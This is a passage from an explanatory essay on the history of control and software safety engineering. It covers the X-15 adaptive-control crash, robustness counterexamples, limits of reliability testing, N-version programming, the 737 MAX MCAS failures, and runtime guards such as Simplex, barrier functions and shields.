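The MH-96 destroyed an aircraft that was already in serious trouble. Barshi and colleagues think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took over manually, as he was supposed to, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. One controller had noticed that the telemetry disagreed with the radar, and another had reported unusually large servo movements, but the radio calls to the cockpit remained reassuring. This is close to what Wiener described,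 except that here people on the ground had some of the information the pilot lacked.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. One accident is not much evidence for judging adaptive control, especially since Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the systems NASA flew as experimental or prototype designs whose performance nobody had seriously tried to optimise.

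### A correct proof about the wrong plant

Early work on adaptive control aimed for better performance. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, theorists then learned that improving performance could reduce stability, and they turned to designing adaptive controllers that they could prove stable. By the end of the 1970s they had proofs for several kinds of controller, and a simple proof takes only a few lines.

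Take a plant with a single lag, y′ = −y + 2u, where u is the control action. The designer wants it to follow a command r in the way that a faster model does, y_m′ = −3y_m + 3r. The controller is

u = k × r − K × y

and the right settings are k = 1.5 and K = 1, but the controller has to find them. As in the MIT rule, it multiplies the error by the signal that each setting acts on:

k′ = −e × r

K′ = e × y

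Let a and c be the amounts by which k and K exceed their right values. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives e′ = −3e + 2(ar − cy). Now consider the quantity

V = e²/2 + a² + c²

The rate of change of V is V′ = −3e² + 2e(ar − cy) − 2aer + 2cey. Everything after the first term cancels, leaving V′ = −3e². V can therefore never increase, so the error and the settings stay bounded whatever the pilot or operator commands.

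The proof is correct, but it assumes that the plant has exactly one lag and that nothing disturbs it. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no physical plant is like this. There is always some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, and there is always some disturbance, even if it is only mains hum. They kept the same plant and added a well-damped part that settles about fifteen times faster. In transfer-function form, the plant became

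2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The first factor is the plant used in the proof, and the second is the neglected part. The first factor alone is stable for any fixed positive K. For the full plant, Routh's criterion gives a limit of K = 17. That looks like a large margin, since the controller needs a K of about 1.

In one of the paper's simulations, the command was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 shifted the output. The model's output stays at zero, so the error e equals the measured output, and the rule for K becomes K′ = e². Since e² is never negative, K never decreases. For any given K, the output settles at 3/(1 + 2K). Starting from the paper's initial value of 0.65 and ignoring brief transients, these two equations give the following course.

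| Seconds | K | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 171 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 551 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 798 | 17 | 0.09 |

After that the plant begins to oscillate. An engineer who watched only the error would have seen it shrink for thirteen minutes, until the plant became unstable. A weaker disturbance only delays the failure, because the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With a disturbance of 0.3 instead of 3, the failure would take about 22 hours, longer than most simulations or acceptance tests would run.

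The system could also fail without slow drift. At 16.1 radians per second, the full plant's response lags half a cycle behind the action, so a correction at that frequency pushes the wrong way. When Rohrs and colleagues included a sine wave of that frequency in the command, the system went unstable while k and K still had values that would have been stable if held fixed. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second caused no trouble in the command, but a disturbance at that frequency produced the slow drift again.

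They concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence on real plants without a backup controller known to be stable or some other "safety net".

In a reply printed in the journal, Karl Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A steady command carries enough information to determine one setting, and this controller was adjusting two. Without disturbances, any pair with k − K = 0.5 makes the output settle exactly at a constant command. The right pair, 1.5 and 1, satisfies this, but so do 17.5 and 17, which are at the edge of instability. Disturbances can therefore push the settings along this line without the output showing it. A command that varies enough, at a low enough frequency, would determine both settings. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", so if normal operation doesn't supply such a command, the controller can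 add small test signals or stop adapting.

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such signals could help, but warned that the system might still tolerate only extremely small disturbances or modelling errors. Åström's explanation is arguably more useful, since engineers can use it to decide when adaptation should be off. It also implies that the more steadily the plant runs, the less the controller can safely learn about it, unless someone disturbs the plant on purpose.

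### Optimal and fragile

Controllers with fixed settings could be just as dependent on their models. In the 1960s many engineers adopted LQG, which computes the controller with the lowest average cost for a linear plant with random noise, where the cost adds up squared errors and squared control effort. The controller runs a model of the plant to estimate its state from noisy measurements, then acts on the estimate. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* lists among the reasons for LQG's popularity that it automates the design and that good models were often available for spacecraft and aircraft. If the controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal design is also guaranteed to stay stable if the actuator is half as strong as expected, or any amount stronger.

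Doyle (1978) showed that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to estimate the state. The full abstract of the paper, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." Doyle was working for Honeywell, which had built the MH-96.

His counterexample was a plant with only two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + noise

x₂′ = x₂ + u + noise

The controller measures x₁, with some error. Suppose the actuator delivers m times what the controller asks for, while the controller's internal model still assumes m = 1. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if

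m < 1 + 1/(f × d), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is how heavily the designer penalises errors relative to effort, and σ is how strong the designer assumes the plant noise to be relative to the sensor noise. If both are 60, then f and d are both 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than expected makes the optimal controller unstable. Increasing q and σ reduces the margin further, although engineers had often thought this would make a design less sensitive.

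The simple cruise control still worked well with a weaker engine, even though it was not optimal for anything. Doyle claimed only that an LQG controller can be optimal and still fragile, so engineers have to check the margins of each design separately.

### Designing for a model that is wrong

From the late 1970s, control theorists increasingly treated the error in the model as part of the design problem. This is the idea of robust control. The designer writes the real plant as

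real plant = model × (1 + Δ)

where Δ is an unknown error whose possible size the designer can state at each frequency. With L the loop gain of the model, define T = L/(1 + L), which is how strongly the loop passes a command at a given frequency through to the output. If the loop is stable with the model itself, and Δ does not add or remove any instability of the plant's own, the loop is stable with every plant in the set so long as

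|T| × (largest size of Δ) < 1

at every frequency. Where the model might be out by a factor of Δ = 5, the loop may pass through less than a fifth of the command. This means giving up fast response at the frequencies where the model is poor, which are usually the high ones. The guarantee is real but covers only the stated set, and the designer still has to know how wrong the model might be.

Engineers developed fixes for adaptive control that limit what the controller can learn. Three common ones all stop the drift in the constant-disturbance example, where K would otherwise exceed 17.

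| Repair | Where K stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never let K exceed 10 | 10 | The designer must know a safe limit beforehand |
| Stop adapting while the error is below 0.2 | 7 | The controller never removes errors smaller than that |
| Let K leak away at 1% a second | About 5.8 | K also leaks away when it was right |

Each of these depends on some knowledge of the plant or the disturbance, and much of the reason for adapting was to avoid needing that knowledge. For example, the leak would fail if the constant disturbance were about 14.5 instead of 3. A cap on the settings also doesn't prevent every failure, because the run with the 16.1-radian command failed while the settings were still within the range that would have been safe if held constant.

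Researchers were still using the counterexample as a test decades later. Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, revisited it with a modified adaptation rule. The rule was designed so that, in the limit of very fast adaptation, engineers can analyse the loop around a linear plant with ordinary linear methods. At least in that limit, they would regain the stability margins they normally rely on.

The repairs have not made adaptive control common. Bitmead wrote in 2025 that it was sobering how few adaptive control systems were in operation outside telecommunications after decades of effort. This is one experienced engineer's judgement, and he gives no count. He adds that telecommunications systems get data informative enough for fast adaptation only by giving up significant throughput, which fits Åström's point about test signals.

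## Software and the reliance on correct design, from the 1980s

Adaptive control stayed rare, but digital computers spread. Engineers first used them to replace analogue controllers and then, because computing power was cheap, gave them many more tasks. A program can use feedback to hold a speed, as Watt's governor did, or a temperature. But software fails differently from a worn valve or a weak engine, and feedback is much less useful against software failures.

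### Faults present from the first day

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the start, so it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. It seems to fail at random only because its environment supplies random inputs, and occasionally one of them triggers a fault.

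In most physical systems, a small change has a small effect. A beam that can carry 40 tonnes can also carry 39, and an engineer can add a safety margin by designing it for 80. A program, however, may handle inputs of 39 and 41 correctly and fail at 40. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, not excessive stress, so a designer can't add a margin by designing for a larger load.

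Spare copies of a program don't protect against errors in its design, because copies given the same inputs produce the same wrong answer at the same time. Spare pumps help because two pumps rarely wear out at once.

Feedback corrects for a plant that differs from the designer's model, as the cruise control did for a weak engine. If the fault is in the controller's program, the loop can drive the plant the wrong way. A pilot or operator may be able to act as a second loop if they have enough time and can see what is going wrong. Otherwise the program has to be right before anyone uses it. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that building the same functions in hardware would avoid the problem, because the design faults come from complexity.

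### Three billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights, which allows about one failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, the official requirement excluded software faults. They thought this exemption unreasonable where engineers quantified every other risk.

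The obvious way to check such a number is to run the program and wait. Suppose it fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour. The chance that it gets through t hours without failing is

(1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−λt)

where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. Now suppose the program has run for t hours without a failure. A tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate at which such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where e^(−λt) = 0.05, so

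λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

| Hours without failure | Time on one copy | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Six weeks | 1 in 333 hours |
| 87,660 | 10 years | 1 in 29,000 hours |
| 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1 in a billion hours |

Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use and that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

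Littlewood and Strigini looked at what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the odds of surviving another t₀ hours are even, and the chance of surviving ten times as long is one in eleven. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, but after a test of 1,000 hours, a conclusion that the program will probably run for a million rests almost entirely on that opinion.

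Fixing faults as they turn up and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except another long run.

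The limit is less severe for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

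### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs for the same job, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testing each version to one in a million is feasible, so independent failures would have let engineers avoid most of the testing problem. Some enthusiasts thought the method would make careful development unnecessary, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

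John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1984 and published their full account, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, and produced 241 true-or-false results in the process. A program entered the experiment after passing 200 random tests, and each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

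Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 700 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | About 1 |
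| Three programs voting, as measured | About 40 |

The middle row follows from the programs' individual failure rates. Voting made the system roughly 17 times more reliable, but it would have been hundreds of times more reliable if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities.

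Programs can fail together even without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails only on a tenth of those. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

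Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as saying that the programmers had followed a casual classroom process, that the problem was too small and that the testing was inadequate. The critics also cited a UCLA project with six versions in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

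Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that different faults can produce failures on the same input. The UCLA project had not tested whether failures were independent, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms. Their strongest evidence was a later study led by NASA, which also rejected independence. It used 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was on the team. The complaint about scale still has some force, since the longest program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had 1,004 lines, but the UCLA programs were also small.

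The critics also said that a voting system fails only when the wrong answers agree. To Knight and Leveson, a system that gives no answer when it should has failed too. Which of them is right seems to depend on the machine. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, and a Swedish railway turned its signals red. Where stopping is safe, disagreement is useful information, but a flight controller that stops is itself a danger. (In the 1990s engineers developed a different arrangement, Simplex, in which a simple controller guards a complicated one.)

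No experiment of this kind could have shown that versions fail independently at the level of reliability aircraft need. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

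The other obstacle to N-version programming was cost, which has fallen. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs cheap enough that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. The 1986 result suggests counting how often the versions fail together before trusting their vote.

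### Evidence from the design

Testing could not give engineers the confidence they needed in a program, so they looked for it in how they had designed and built the program. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a chain that begins with hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. Engineers use these hazards to derive requirements, which describe what should happen in the world. A specification then describes what the system will do to meet the requirements, and the code implements the specification.

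For the cruise control, a requirement might be that the car stays within 1 mph of the set speed. The specification might be to open the throttle ten degrees for each mph of measured shortfall. Reviewers have to check that the requirement is safe, that the specification would satisfy it, and that the code follows the specification. They also have to check that any code that doesn't come from a requirement, such as unused parts of a software library, can do no harm.

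| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to code | Each requirement has code that meets it, and the remaining code is harmless | The requirements are right and complete |
| Formal verification | One mathematical description is consistent with another | Both descriptions match reality, and the proof tools are sound |
| A process standard such as DO-178 | The developers did the prescribed work | That work leaves few faults, and someone rated the hazard correctly |
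| A safety case | The reasons for trusting the system are explicit and open to challenge | The evidence is sound and nobody has overlooked a hazard |

Formal verification is the only one of these that can cover every input, which testing cannot do. But a proof that the cruise-control program responds correctly to the number it reads does not prove that the number is the car's speed. Mechanical engineers allow for such gaps between model and reality with a margin of strength, but software seldom has an equivalent. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they put the number of such problems at zero. Proof tools have improved a great deal since then, but they don't close the gap between the model and the world.

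DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, now in revision C, requires more checking where a failure would do more harm. At the highest level, developers must test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "if the wheels are down and the speed is low", that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. The standard does not convert this work into a failure rate. It also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods did not produce results anyone could have confidence in.

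A development process with a good record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If it has produced n successes in n attempts, and an observer started with no opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success next time as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 successes, the next product still has a one in 22 chance of falling short. They considered even this estimate optimistic, because the next product is never quite like the earlier ones.

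A safety case, or more generally an assurance case, brings the different kinds of evidence together. It breaks a main claim, such as that an aircraft is safe to fly from certain airports, into smaller claims until each rests on a test, a proof, an inspection or some other observation. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the claims should be explicit because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Explicit claims also let a reviewer challenge a particular step. The argument can still be bad, and a neat diagram may make it look better than it is.

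Bloomfield and Rushby explain how such work could justify confidence that testing alone cannot. Suppose the reviewers are 90% sure that a program has no faults, and it has then run for m hours without failing. If it does have faults, let x be the chance that it would have got through those m hours anyway. The chance of getting through another 10m hours is

(0.9 + 0.1 × x¹¹) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x)

Even at the worst value of x, about 0.78, this comes to 93%. An observer who started with no opinion would put it at 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the result to build experience gradually. Testing for 10,000 hours would support 100,000 hours of flight in the first year, and that year's flying would support the next.

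The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the 93% comes from the reviewers' judgement. They had put the chance of no faults at 90%, so the program's chance of surviving any length of time was already at least 90% before anyone ran it. The result is only as reliable as that judgement, which nobody can test directly.

Even so, software in commercial aircraft has a very good safety record. John Rushby writes in notes on the SRI website that commercial aircraft have had no crashes or serious incidents due to software, though he writes this while discussing two crashes that many people blamed on software.

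### MCAS

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The MAX's new engines were too big to hang under the wing of a low-slung 1960s design, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, the engine casings generated lift that helped raise the nose. The pilot then needed less pull on the control column as the angle increased, which certification rules do not allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept the column from getting lighter by moving the horizontal tail to push the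 nose down.

According to Rushby on the SRI site, the original MCAS acted only when the angle was steep and an accelerometer registered high g-forces. Boeing later wanted it to act in gentler manoeuvres and removed the second condition, which left MCAS dependent on one angle sensor. The limit on tail movement also rose to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian accident report quoted by AirInsight, an aviation website.

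If the single angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS read too high in ordinary flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. Lowering the nose could not correct the sensor's error, so MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among its safety issues. MCAS had ample control authority and acted fast enough, but its measurement of the aircraft's angle was wrong.

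Boeing had considered unwanted movement of the tail and rated its effect in normal flight as "Major". According to the Indonesian report, this rating did not require the company to analyse the failure more rigorously. AirlineRatings, which quotes the report, says the design relied on FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. An international panel of regulators found that MCAS was never treated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents, Reuters reported.

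As far as Rushby knows, the software met its requirements. He places the fault under ARP 4754A, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems, rather than under DO-178C. Neither a perfect trace from requirements to code nor a proof that the code met its specification would have revealed the fault. DO-178 would not have caught it either, because the amount of checking the standard requires depends on a hazard rating, which in this case was too low.

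Rushby's distinction helps someone decide which standard to repair, but it also makes it easier for him to maintain that no crashes have been due to software, because a crash is attributed to the requirement whenever the program correctly implements a bad one. He concedes that software lets developers build systems too complicated for them to understand fully, and that Boeing could not have contemplated the MAX without software.

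### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, who had run the 27-program experiment with Knight, later argued that safety engineers should look beyond faulty parts. *Engineering a Safer World* sets out her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem for a whole organisation. Lawmakers set limits for regulators, regulators for companies, managers for engineers and operators, and operators for the machine. Each level needs feedback from the one below and a reasonably accurate model of what it controls. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even when every component works as specified.

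The MCAS case fits this description well. The regulator did not adequately understand what MCAS had become. Boeing's engineers had the wrong model of how quickly a crew would react, and the crews' model of the aircraft left out MCAS. A second angle-of-attack sensor would have removed the most direct cause of the crashes, but it would not have corrected any of these flawed models.

However, an investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always find a missing piece of feedback, so a good fit after the event is not strong evidence for the model. A better test is whether it finds hazards beforehand. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to do this, and researchers have since applied it to AI systems. STAMP doesn't supply a failure rate, so it doesn't solve the billion-hour problem.

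Leveson also disagrees with many researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how people keep complicated systems working when conditions change. The blog Surfing Complexity summarises the dispute. Leveson holds that the design should control every hazard, so an accident means the design failed to control one. In her view, engineers have not done their job if safety depends on operators improvising. Resilience engineers reply that every design is incomplete and that operators always have to make up for what it lacks. They argue that this improvisation usually makes the system safer, but that investigators tend to notice it only when it has contributed to an accident.

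The blog's author thinks that both are right in their milder forms, since relying on improvisation is dangerous but unavoidable. MCAS supports this view. A failed sensor is an ordinary event that the design should have handled, as Leveson would argue. But Boeing had also relied on pilots to cope when MCAS activated wrongly, without telling them about the system, which is a poor way to depend on human adaptation.

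The stronger versions differ on how far designers can predict behaviour that arises from the interaction of many parts. A comment under the post quotes an unpublished paper in which Leveson writes of engineered systems that "the design is known, and it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior." This is plainly true of a thermostat and was arguably true of MCAS, though nobody at Boeing or the FAA worked out the combined behaviour in time. For a learned component, which has no written rules to inspect, it is doubtful even that the design is known.

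## Guarding an untrusted controller with a simple one, from the 1990s

Engineers can sometimes use a complicated controller they cannot verify, as long as a simpler part can overrule it in time. They then have to verify only the simpler part. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a guard monitors the system as it runs and switches to a fallback, such as braking to a stop, while the fallback can still keep the system safe. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s.

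### A sorting program that is always right

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow method, Bubble Sort, is correct, but can't prove anything about a much faster program. The programmer can still use the fast program safely, in four steps:

1. Run the two programs in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in the fast one cannot damage the slow one.
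2. Let the fast program move items only through a small verified routine, which cannot add, delete or change any of them.
3. Check that the finished list is in order.
4. If the list is out of order, or the fast program has not finished by a deadline, sort the items with Bubble Sort.

Without the second step, the fast program could return a list of zeros, which would pass the check. Checking the order of a million items takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them takes about 20 million with a fast method and up to 500 billion with Bubble Sort. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting.

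Checking a controller's commands is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is right. Sha's guard instead checks where a command would take the plant. It rejects any command that might put the plant in a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover it, and allows all others, even poor ones. The untrusted controller can also be a person, such as a patient who presses a button on a hospital pump to get morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

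### How Simplex works

Simplex began as a way to change factory software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused an improvement, even though it had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Running several copies of the program and taking a vote on their outputs would not have helped him. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version outvotes the new one, and if they upgrade a majority, the new version wins the vote even when a bug makes its output wrong.

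Simplex therefore uses two controllers, which may give different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks. Both keep the passengers alive, but passengers would not want to wear masks for the whole flight. The design has four parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Complex controller | Normally runs the plant; nobody has to verify it |
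| Simple controller | Brings the plant back to safety; engineers verify it |
| Recoverable region | The set of states from which the simple controller can still do this |
| Switching rule | Hands control to the simple controller before the plant can leave that region |

For the fault that grows by 10% a minute against a strongest correction of one unit a minute, the recoverable region is every size below ten units, as Kalman's point about limited actuators implied. But a guard that waited until the fault reached ten would act too late, because the complex controller could make things worse between checks. At worst it pushes the wrong way at full strength, and a fault of size x grows in T minutes to

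x × e^(0.1T) + 10 × (e^(0.1T) − 1)

The guard has to switch while this figure is still below ten.

| Time between checks | Fault size at which the guard must switch |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9.7 |
| 1 minute | 8.1 |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 |
| 7 minutes or more | The complex controller can never run safely |

Most plants have several state variables, and engineers often approximate the recoverable region with an ellipsoid. They look for a matrix P such that xᵀPx, where x now lists all the state variables, keeps falling while the simple controller is running. The ellipsoid is the set of states with xᵀPx below some limit. It is usually smaller than the true recoverable region, so using it is safe but makes the guard switch earlier than necessary.

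The Boeing 777 follows the same principle, according to Sha. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

A simple backup is also a good use of a limited budget. Lecture slides based on Sha's, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, assume that a program of complexity C, built with effort E, survives for a time t with probability

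R = e^(−kCt/E)

where k is a constant. Take a program that would run for ten years on average before failing if it received the whole budget.

| Use of the same budget | Chance of surviving one year |
|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% |
| Three versions voting, a third of the budget each | 83.3% |
| One version and a backup a tenth as complex, half the budget each | 99.6% |

Three versions do worse than one because each gets so little effort. But the formula is an assumption, not derived from data. The last row also assumes that the switch always works and that the two programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt. The backup keeps the system safe but doesn't do the complex program's job. Still, a backup with a tenth of the complexity has so large an advantage that the ranking would stay the same even with fairly large errors in these assumptions.

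### A braking guard

A guard for a car shows what such a guarantee rests on. Suppose a learned controller drives towards a stationary obstacle, and the guard can do only one thing, which is to brake fully. It has to act at a distance of

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 20 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s² and a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 m to stop. If the guard brakes at that distance, the car stops just short of the obstacle. This calculation does not depend on the learned controller, so designers can retrain the controller without affecting the guarantee.

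The guarantee does depend on the distance measurement, the brakes and the delay. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 10 m, the guard acts when the obstacle is really 29.3 m away. The car covers 6 m before the brakes take hold, which leaves 23.3 m for braking, and it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3) ≈ 11 m/s

or about 39 km/h.

| What differs from the guard's assumptions | Speed at impact |
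|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The sensor overestimates the distance by 1 m | 3.5 m/s |
| The sensor overestimates the distance by 10 m | 11.0 m/s |
| The delay is 0.8 s | 11.0 m/s |
| The road is wet and the brakes give only 4 m/s² | 11.5 m/s |

The impact speed grows with the square root of the distance error, so even a small error matters. An engineer who knows the sensor is never off by more than 10 m can restore the guarantee by making the guard act at 49.3 m. The car will then brake for some obstacles that the learned controller was about to avoid.

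### Gentler ways to intervene

A Simplex guard does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. The designer chooses a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive when the state is acceptable and negative when it is not, and requires at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

for some positive constant α. As h approaches zero, the condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly. An h that starts positive stays at or above its starting value times e^(−αt), and so never becomes negative.

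For a plant of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control action, the guard solves a small optimisation problem at each step. It picks the u that

minimises |u − u_proposed|², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α × h(x)

If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the guard passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the guard changes the action just enough to satisfy the condition. Engineers call such a guard a safety filter.

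The distance to the obstacle would be a bad choice of h for the car, because a car 5 m from a wall at 20 m/s still has a positive distance. A better choice subtracts the braking distance. With distance d, speed v and no delay, h = d − v²/12, and the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

u ≤ 6 × (αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with α set to 1 per second, the filter works as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | What the filter allows |
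|---|---|
| 60 m | Acceleration of up to 2 m/s² |
| 53 m | No acceleration |
| 50 m | Braking of at least 1 m/s² |
| 40 m | Braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| 33 m | Full braking, 6 m/s² |

A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With α at 3, the car could still hold its speed at 40 m.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list several drawbacks in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. Finding a valid h for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators is an open problem. The optimisation may have no solution when the actuators are too weak or two constraints conflict, and it may not finish in time. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the control jerky and wears out the actuators.

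Shields do a similar job for systems with a finite number of states. Engineers developed them for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and trial and error is dangerous in a real car. The designer starts with the set W₀ of all states in which no accident has happened, and then repeatedly removes states that could lead to one:

Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ with at least one action after which every possible next state is also in Wₙ

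When no more states drop out, the remaining set W is the recoverable region. In each state, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in W.

For example, a toy car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and then it advances as many squares as its new speed. Stopping from speed 3 takes three squares, because the car advances two squares and then one as it brakes. At speed 3 with only two free squares, it can no longer avoid a crash. With five free squares, the shield allows only braking, because keeping speed 3 would leave the car with two. With six, the shield also allows the car to keep its speed.

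A learner behind such a shield can try any action during training without crashing, if the model is right. But the designer has to list everything the environment might do, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with a hundred values each give 10²⁰ states, too many to go through one by one.

### Guards at work

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding in 2014, is probably the clearest case of a guard in everyday service. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have passed out in a hard turn or may be concentrating on a target. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the recovery itself and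 then returns control to the pilot.

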